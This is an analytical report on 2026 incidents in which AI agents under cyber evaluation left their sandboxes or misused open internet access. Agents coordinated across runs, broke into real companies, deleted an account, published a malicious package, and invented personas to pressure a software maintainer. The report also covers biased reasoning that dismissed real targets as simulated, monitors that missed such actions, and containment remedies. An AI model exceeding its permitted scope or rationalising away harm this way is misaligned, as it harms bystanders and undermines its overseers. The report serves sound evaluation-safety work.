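OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, shared tools and passed on notes when their own runs were about to end. Because of this cross-contamination, the scores of those runs no longer measured single attempts.

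A simple example shows how much sharing can distort a score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task, and an evaluator gives it ten separate runs. On average, one run passes. Now suppose that any run that finds the answer gives it to the other nine. The chance that at least one run finds it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so the model appears to have a 65% chance of solving the task instead of 10%. The evaluator also has less evidence than before. The ten runs now pass or fail together, so they are worth no more than one.

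Sharing can lower scores too. Some agents gave up their own chances in order to gather information for the others, and several crashed or ended their runs in the process. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to finish early after others urged it to, as part of an experiment on the scorer. An evaluator who knew only that the runs had been in contact couldn't tell whether to adjust the scores up or down.

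Together, the agents also achieved things that Wijk and colleagues believe a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even given a long time. A group's ability is worth measuring, but this test wasn't meant to measure it.

Under the weakest-evidence rule from *AI Sandboxes*, runs that used the message board can't support a claim that one model can solve a task unaided, because they weren't isolated. But isolation isn't needed to show that a large group of these agents can break into a real company's systems, and Hugging Face's log is strong evidence that they can. OpenAI similarly said in July that the hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to the real world. The containment failure harmed Hugging Face, but it also produced evidence that a sealed sandbox could not have supplied.

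Contamination also passed from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier runs had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator control. If evaluators had scored that model on breaking into the service, its score would have partly reflected work done in the earlier runs.

The incident also affected other people's tests. The agents took private CyberGym files, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face, where later models may learn from it.

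### OpenAI's planned changes

By 26 August, OpenAI had made some changes and planned others under four headings: security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Several of the changes also protect the validity of test results, although none of the headings is about that.

| What the change protects | Changes |
|---|---|
| The world from the model | Run high-risk code in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation. Prevent runs and hijacked services from changing their own network limits. |
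| The evaluation from cheating | Train models to report a broken task or stop safely. Grade how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. |
| Runs from each other | Remove Artifactory from the research environment. Isolate, restrict or replace other supporting services. Train models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. |
| Both the world and the evaluation | Cut high-risk runs off from the internet, including indirect routes. Monitor the models' written reasoning. Build tools to stop an evaluation quickly. |

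Removing Artifactory closes the route the agents used, but some runs will still need outside material. OpenAI will let high-risk runs use a cached internet service when their work requires it. The company already had a web cache before the incident, and in May agents in training used it to create files on Hugging Face. As with packages, a cache protects both the world and the evaluation better if staff choose its contents beforehand.

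Monitoring can protect both the world and the evaluation because an agent's reasoning may reveal a plan to cheat before the agent leaves the sandbox. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When an alert is in the most severe category, responders should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

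OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, responders had an alert and knew about the message board, but they let the evaluation continue.

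Restoring the safeguards would protect the world more directly. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI runs these tests to find the most a model can do, and cautious instructions might also make a model try less hard at the permitted task. Before relying on such instructions, evaluators would need to compare scores with and without them.

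Training models to recognise broken tasks involves a similar trade-off. A model that reports an impossible task gives the evaluator a correct result and has less reason to look for a way out. But if it also gives up on tasks that are just very hard, the evaluator will underestimate what it can do.

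## Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations: a boundary everyone believed was sealed

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its Claude models had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been offline. Some had. The connection was already open, so they hadn't needed to find a flaw in the sandbox, as OpenAI's agents had.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model and organisation.

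All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises in an environment that belonged to Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The two companies had misunderstood each other about the connection, and neither knew that the environment was online.

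As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had left out the filters that block hacking in its public models, though it kept the models' safety training. The tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so personnel protection held. Environmental protection failed, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

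### What the models did

The four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 had the most serious effects. The fictional target company had the same name as a real company's website. After failing to get the flag from the simulated target, the model found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. In that run, it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site.

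Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner for new packages, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.

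An internal research model lost its target partway through an evaluation because the environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. While looking for another way to the flag, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. It had tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and had concluded that this internet was a sealed replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack.

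Anthropic missed a fourth incident in July and found it in August, while collecting records for METR. It described the case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

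### How the open connection spoiled the tests

None of the real companies held the flag, so the considerable time the models spent in their systems couldn't earn a pass. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish its package, which meant getting past the sign-up checks of PyPI and real email providers. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was an intended solution, but even if it was, those checks were not part of the planned exercise.

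The research model and the early Opus 4.6 no longer had a working target, so their failures are as uninformative as failures on ExploitGym's impossible tasks.

Separate runs may also have contaminated one another. Inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. If so, the company's server had become a shared store for separate runs, much as the package service did at OpenAI.

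The false statement in the prompt affected the results too. Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with small changes to measure their effect. In unmodified replays, Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's site about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator prohibited it in a note. Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original upload after a line of output showed plainly that it was on the live public internet, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

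The models' actions therefore depended heavily on what the evaluators had told them. Under the weakest-evidence rule from *AI Sandboxes*, these runs can support a claim that the models have the skill to break into poorly defended companies, but they are much weaker evidence of what a correctly informed model would do.

The six runs with break-ins in the July review would barely change an average over all 141,006 runs. That count would leave out a model that used the open connection only to look up a hint. Such a model would have harmed nobody, but its score would also be wrong.

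### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. There was a good case for this reading, because security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that the target is real. The models also had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing any goal but the flag.

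Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, still describes a failure of operational security but adds two alignment problems. The September assessment calls these recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too much on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

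The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified real systems in about 1% of its steps. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies hadn't read Anthropic's assurance that everything was a simulation. If the original model trusted that assurance, it had some reason to discount realistic evidence.

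In one set of replays, Anthropic added signs that the registry was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took further steps outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. A mistaken belief that the target wasn't real therefore can't fully explain the model's behavior.

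The research model's decision to stop looked better in July than it does now. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Suppose that every further ten actions carried the same chance, independently of the ones before. The probability that the model would still be attacking after 120 actions would then be

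0.945¹² ≈ 0.51

If the decisions were not independent, and a model that carried on once was likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know whether this or independence is closer to the truth.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been offline, and better-behaved models would have done less harm once they got out. But evaluators can't count on a model to behave well while they're still testing how it behaves. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

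### Practices for outside evaluators

Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices, which it also follows internally:

| Practice | What it protects | How |
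|---|---|---|
| Use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default | Both | The model can't reach strangers' systems, and answers can't come in from the web |
| Allow one outside connection, to the model's own interface | Both | Evaluators have a single route to guard |
| Keep the keys to that interface outside the sandbox | Mainly the world | The model can't take the keys and use them elsewhere |
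| Verify the configuration before every evaluation | Both | An open connection can let harm out and answers in |
| Have the model try to escape beforehand, ideally inside a second sandbox | Mainly the world | Evaluators find weaknesses early, and the outer sandbox contains a successful escape |
| Confirm that each task is solvable | Both | The model has less reason to look elsewhere, and a failure means something |
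| State boundaries as instructions | Both | The model knows what is off limits, and evaluators can interpret a violation |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live | Both | Evaluators can stop a harmful run and exclude a spoiled one |

The offline sandbox best protects both the world and the evaluation. A cabinet's airflow has to balance the two protections, but an offline sandbox has no network connection to carry anything in or out, so evaluators don't have to trade one against the other. In Biba's terms, neither the world nor the evaluation ranks above the other.

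The sandbox still needs a connection to the model's interface so that the test software can send the model the latest output and receive its next action. This exception to the isolation is much narrower than a package service with access to the whole internet. Keeping the sandbox offline also doesn't remove threats already inside it, such as an answer left in a file or a scorer that the model can alter.

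### Checking every route before a run

A sandbox that is meant to be offline protects nothing if it is actually online, so its protection depends on verifying that it is isolated. Biosafety cabinets usually get a yearly check, but Anthropic asks for sandboxes to be checked before every evaluation, which makes sense when changing one network setting can connect the sandbox to the internet.

The four incidents also show that that check has to cover every machine and credential the model might obtain if it succeeds at its task. Opus 4.7 worked in a container with a direct internet connection, which trying to load an outside page would have revealed. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise. The research model went through its target machines, which had internet access even though its own machine didn't, and the early Opus 4.6 found the same route. Someone who tested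 only the machine where the model starts could have declared those last two sandboxes sealed.

Misconfigurations may be a more common problem than true escapes. Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach something forbidden. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside.

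Looking for an open connection afterwards takes far more work than checking for one beforehand. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The January intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and a check beforehand could have prevented it.

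The escape test can catch weaknesses that a checklist might miss. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for flaws and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. A failed attempt gives only limited reassurance, since a later run may have more time or better luck. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length before evaluations with hundreds or thousands of runs.

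### Solvable tasks, clear instructions and live monitoring

Checking beforehand that the task was solvable would not have caught the problem in two of the incidents. The research model's target was working when the run began and shut down a day later, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own target. In long runs, evaluators also need to keep checking that the target is still available.

A working way to quit would also help. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of the target going down.

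Anthropic recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the statement about access becomes false, and the model may then treat real systems as simulated. The instruction applies whatever the network settings, and it makes a violation easier to interpret, because a model that goes online has disobeyed it and can't have been misled by it.

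But instructions can become less effective over a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before one of its harmful actions, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the action. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run may be even less effective, so evaluators still need a barrier and a monitor.

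Anthropic's new live monitor blocks an attempt to escape or aggressively probe the test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. In tests on the incident records, it caught the behaviour reliably. An older monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

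But hiding the reasoning from monitors isn't a general solution, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. Evaluators may do better to run two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without. A monitor that stops runs can also affect the score, since a false alarm ends a legitimate attempt. Evaluators should record such runs separately and not count them as failures.

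### What it costs to switch off the live web

The August practices allow exceptions for tests that need the internet, if Anthropic and its partner can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. In October, Anthropic went further with its own tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude misused real websites, some of them belonging to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. The company sorts the cases into four groups:

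- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives an example of the second kind, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

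Some of these actions could spoil a result as well as bother an outsider. If a test measures how well a model finds information with a limited tool, a model that evades the limits hasn't shown that it can find the information within them.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The suspension is temporary while the company strengthens its monitoring and safeguards, according to 24matins' *Anthropic : des agents IA contournent des protections et sèment le trouble* (2026). The suspension doesn't by itself cover internal use, where some of the reported actions took place.

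For tests of skill, the loss may be modest. Evaluators can save a set of web pages beforehand, as they can with software packages. But they can't use saved pages to test whether a model copes with a page that has just changed, a site that blocks automated visitors or a search engine's current results.

Tests of conduct lose more from isolation. A saved web page can't put a model in contact with a real police officer, and evaluators can imitate only the situations they think of. Before the summer, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

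A model may also notice that an imitation is fake. In a simulated version of the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. They might behave well on a real website, or they might convince themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 had. An offline test can't easily distinguish between these possibilities, because any evidence of a simulation that the model finds may be genuine.

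## The UK AI Security Institute's open cyber range: realism bought with containment

Anthropic's tests were online by mistake, but UK AISI deliberately gave internet access to the hacking evaluation it ran in July 2026. Some of the models used that access to target people who had nothing to do with the test, which they could do without escaping from anything.

### Why the internet was on

A sealed test can make a model look less dangerous than it is. A human attacker can download a missing tool or look up the weaknesses of an unfamiliar program, while a model in a sealed network may fail because it can do neither.

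UK AISI wanted to know what models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full ability. Both choices were common practice in tests of the most advanced models.

Models don't need access to the whole internet to download tools. UK AISI meant the models to attack only its own simulated network, so it did not want to measure what they could do to strangers. The access that let a model open accounts and send messages made the test more realistic, since real attackers do trick strangers, but no evaluator could allow a model to do that.

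### What happened in the 122 runs

UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated computer network built for security exercises, with an existing one. It tested seven models across the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. OpenAI (2026) described the task in a statement on 4 August. Each model had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a flag. The prompt listed the networks the model was allowed to attack and several systems it was not, but gave no rules for using the open internet.

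Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. UK AISI says the 19 were not separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code and put pressure on the project's real maintainer, who rejected the code. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

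### The institute's machines and everyone else's

Each run took place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the programs inside it from the physical machine and the rest of the network. This boundary protected UK AISI's other systems, and it held. However, no agent tried to break out of it or attack the institute, perhaps because the open internet offered an easier route. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well the virtual machines would withstand a determined attempt.

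Nothing comparable protected the public. UK AISI's setup was like a biosafety cabinet with personnel protection but no environmental protection, which draws air away from the worker and blows it unfiltered into the street.

UK AISI's own guidelines treat these as separate choices. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three axes of isolation, and evaluators pick a level on each to suit the test:

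| Axis | What it restricts | Setting in the July test |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | The tools a model may use and whether it can run code | Models could run code and install new tools |
| Host | Escape into the machine that runs the sandbox | Virtual machines |
| Network | Contact with outside systems, including the internet | Open internet access |

Strong isolation on one axis can't make up for weak isolation on another. A better virtual machine would not have protected the software maintainer, because the agent sent its messages through a route the evaluators had opened.

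The toolkit also protects the test result to some extent. The software that runs the test sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so a model can't edit that software directly. UK AISI warns that an agent inside the sandbox might in future attack the software through the data the agent sends back.

A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from UK AISI's technical report that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. The bystander's isolation contained the attack after the evaluator's precautions had failed to.

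### What came back in

The open connection also let runs affect one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that its model GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

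An evaluator can wipe a shared package service like OpenAI's between runs, but resetting a virtual machine does not remove what agents have left on GitHub. UK AISI had to work with GitHub to remove that material, which protected GitHub's users and kept agents in later tests from finding it.

In its other out-of-scope action, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to try to make a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet. This could have given outsiders a more direct way in, by letting them send requests to the server during the evaluation. The attempt failed, and OpenAI knows of no outside machine that contacted the server.

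This contamination makes it hard to turn the counts into rates. The shares of affected runs are:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looks too large to be chance. Suppose the two models were equally likely to go out of scope and no run affected any other. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, the probability that at most one of the ten affected runs would be GPT-5.6 Sol's is

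[C(43, 10) + 35 × C(43, 9)] / C(78, 10) ≈ 0.017

But the runs did affect one another, so the calculation overstates the evidence. If, for example, five of the nine Mythos 5 runs had gone out of scope only because they found an earlier agent's accounts, just four would have done so unprompted, or about 9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure has the same weakness, although its attempt to expose a server doesn't seem to have depended on the borrowed token. Mythos 5 is probably the more reckless of the two, but we can't tell from these runs by how much.

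Even without messages between agents, the open internet would make such a test hard to repeat. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti describe this problem in malware analysis in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*. A sample's behaviour depends on the state of outside computers that the sandbox doesn't control, so the same sample can behave differently the next time it runs.

UK AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some of the runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the prompt marked the intended entry point as off limits. If so, a model could pass only by disobeying the prompt, and the score would penalise the restraint that evaluators hope to see.

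### Causes, and whether anyone should have been surprised

The misconfigured prompts explain only part of the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI also blames the models' persistence, the difficulty of the task, the open internet and the lack of explicit limits on using it. It had thought such limits unnecessary for models with alignment training.

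A later experiment suggests how much an explicit limit might have helped. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, when the model was working from a summary of its earlier progress. They added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then let the model continue with a simulated internet. With 16 such additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three.

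That is a large effect for one instruction, but three failed runs out of 25 are far too many for a barrier. Operators would normally put such a limit in the prompt, where it might work better than it did in a summary. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

UK AISI also caught the problem late, as it had no system monitoring the evaluation in real time. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the timeline of the attack on the software project covers 34.5 hours, and the attack might have lasted longer if the agent had not used Tor.

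Critics thought the outcome was predictable. Willison was surprised to learn that the agents had no network sandboxing, and called their attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were off too. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* asks why anyone was surprised that a model used social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack) when its training data describes the practice so often.

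The timing supports them. On 21 July, four days before UK AISI's evaluation began, OpenAI had announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. UK AISI accepts that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as abilities advanced. Still, a foreseeable risk can rarely lead to an incident. The agents had the same open connection in all 122 runs, and UK AISI found nothing out of scope in 112 of them. At that overall rate, a set of 12 independent trial runs would have shown no problem about 36% of the time.

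The law firm Pinsent Masons reports a less persuasive suspicion, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new products. UK AISI is a government body with no models to sell, and the incident reflected badly on its precautions.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, including checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, says the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, which was previously the default for cyber ranges. The institute's other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls.

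### How malware researchers let their samples online

Fine-grained control of this kind has a precedent in the study of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take commands from a remote controller. To learn what a botnet program does, researchers have to run it. It may send spam or attack other machines if they give it an unrestricted connection, but if they seal it off, it receives no commands and will almost certainly fail to behave normally.

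Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011), in *GQ*, describe a system they had operated for six years that decides separately about every connection the malware attempts:

1. An infected machine tries to contact another computer. A gateway stands between the infected machines and the internet, and it first diverts the attempt to a containment server.
2. The containment server looks up the rules for that machine and returns a verdict.
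3. The gateway carries out the verdict. A separate filter limits the number of connections, in case a rule is too generous.

GQ has six verdicts, and each could have a use in a cyber range:

| Verdict | What GQ does | Possible use in a cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Lets the connection through unchanged | Downloading a tool from an approved address |
| Limit | Lets it through at a restricted rate | Preventing a scan from flooding an approved site |
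| Drop | Blocks it | Refusing connections to Tor |
| Redirect | Sends it to a different destination | Supplying packages from a copy that staff have checked |
| Reflect | Sends it to a stand-in server in the laboratory | Receiving emails meant for real people |
| Rewrite | Changes the contents on the way | Removing a secret key from a request |

Kreibich and colleagues first run a new malware sample with no outside access, sending all its traffic to a "sink server" that accepts anything and gives no meaningful reply. They study what the malware was trying to do, allow the traffic they believe is safe as narrowly as they can, and run it again. For example, a rule might permit only web requests that follow one pattern, since permitting all web traffic would also let attacks through. They repeat this until the malware can receive its commands and do little else.

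GQ can be very selective about which connections it lets out. In one of its activity reports, on a spam program called Grum, the system let through 682 connections to Grum's controller and redirected 144,997 email delivery attempts to a laboratory server. Fewer than one connection in 200 reached the outside world, yet the program kept working and the researchers could collect its spam.

The researchers also learned things from strict rules that they would have missed under a looser policy. In 2008 they were running relay machines for the Storm botnet, and articles at the time often said that such relays did nothing malicious themselves. GQ blocked everything except the controller's orders, and the sink server began receiving unexpected attempts to transfer files. The botnet's operator was trying to use the relays to plant malicious code in other people's web pages. Researchers who trusted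 the articles might have let the attack happen.

A spam program called Waledac stopped working in GQ because the laboratory's stand-in server didn't greet it as Google's mail server would. The researchers therefore let it send one harmless test message to a real Gmail server. Google recognised an odd word in Waledac's greeting, and the researchers' machines ended up on a blacklist.

This threatened the measurement as well as the researchers' reputation. Other networks filter traffic from blacklisted machines, and malware may change its behaviour when its connections start to fail. A small lapse in containment can therefore bias the results it was meant to make more realistic. The researchers stopped the test messages and later had the stand-in server fetch the real mail server's greeting and pass it on, so the malware got a realistic reply and the spam stayed inside.

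The same approach could have let agents download tools, which was UK AISI's stated purpose. It would have needed rules for individual requests, because an agent can both download a program from GitHub and post a message there. Blocking posts would have protected the maintainer and kept agents from leaving notes for one another. GQ separates its experiments into "subfarms" with their own rules, but agents in separate subfarms could still exchange messages on GitHub if both were allowed to post.

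Containment rules are harder to write for AI agents than for most malware. A botnet program tends to repeat itself, so researchers can learn its behavior over several runs, while an agent may try something new each time. An allowlist, which blocks everything not on it, still contains new attempts, but it may also block a harmless tool and make the agent fail unfairly. Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording every blocked request, adding any harmless ones to the list, and repeating the run.

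Kreibich and colleagues acknowledge that writing the rules is slow manual work, and GQ had no automatic way to verify them. They also expect the method to fail if attacks become impossible to tell apart from ordinary control messages. Another group, which ran a system called Botlab, had already given up part of its work because even a harmless-looking message might cause infected machines elsewhere to do damage.

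When GQ can't protect both the outside world and the measurement, Kreibich and colleagues give up the measurement. They accept that a sample may not run under tight rules, but say they can guarantee that it harms nobody. UK AISI's July configuration instead put realism ahead of containment.

### Simulating the internet

Evaluators can avoid choosing what to let through by simulating the outside world. Järviniemi and colleagues did this on a larger scale in 100 hacking scenarios, in which Claude Opus 5 generated simulated replies to the tested model's commands. Each scenario began after earlier attempts at the task had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%.

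No real person was at risk, and agents had no shared website where they could leave accounts for later runs. These rates are therefore easier to compare than those from July. They don't estimate how often the models would do the same in an ordinary evaluation, because every run started from a situation that may push a model towards drastic action.

The weakness is realism. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its command results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed incident. Malware researchers have a similar problem with programs that stop working when they detect a virtual machine. GQ runs those programs on physical computers, but real hardware wouldn't make an invented website more convincing to a model.

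As with Anthropic's simulations, a model that thinks its victims are imaginary may do things it wouldn't do to real people, but one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. Newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 did, but they were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

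They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said the real maintainer was simulated, sometimes for poor reasons. For instance, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have created the person it was attacking.

A simulated reply is less useful for measuring skill because it can't show whether an attack works on real software. Evaluators could keep real software inside the cyber range and simulate only the internet beyond it. A model would then have to defeat real defences to reach the flag, but any message it sent to someone outside the range would go to a simulated recipient.

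## Benchmarks with web access: results spoiled from outside while nothing harmful gets out

Some tests depend on real web pages, which a simulated internet keeps out. A search agent is a model that looks things up online before it answers, so evaluators have to let it read real pages to test its research skill. The agent may harm nobody and send out only search queries, but if it finds the test answers online, its score no longer measures that skill.

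Outside material can spoil a benchmark result in three ways. The test questions may have been in the model's training data. The model may find the answers online during the test. Or someone may plant a page or file to mislead the model or raise its score.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts information about an answer as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability the test is meant to measure. Looking up a journal article is therefore fine in a test of search skills but spoils a test of what a model can work out unaided.

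### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are published, so the training text can include test problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of this contamination by causing it on purpose. They trained small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed copies of the MATH benchmark's test set into the training text. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The training text included no copies for some models and from one to 3,162 for others.

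Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) long, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up only about 2% of its training text.

The models had memorised the solutions rather than learned to solve the problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, scores fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was close to zero.

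Even a single copy had an effect, though it didn't show in the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss *L*, which is how badly a model predicts the text of the correct solutions, and fitted a formula to it:

*L* = *E* + *K* / *C*ᵅ

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *E*, *K* and α depend on the number of copies. As *C* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the loss approaches *E* but cannot fall below it. *E* was 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies. With just one copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594. If the formula holds at any scale, an uncontaminated model could not match those models with any amount of training.

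These models are tiny by current standards, so the threshold of about 100 copies may not apply to large ones. Large models can also gain from contamination, though. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports tests on deliberately contaminated models, including one with 34 billion parameters. Under the milder of two treatments, that model's accuracy gains ranged from 5.5% to 83.1%. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, so a developer who checked only this ability could miss the contamination.

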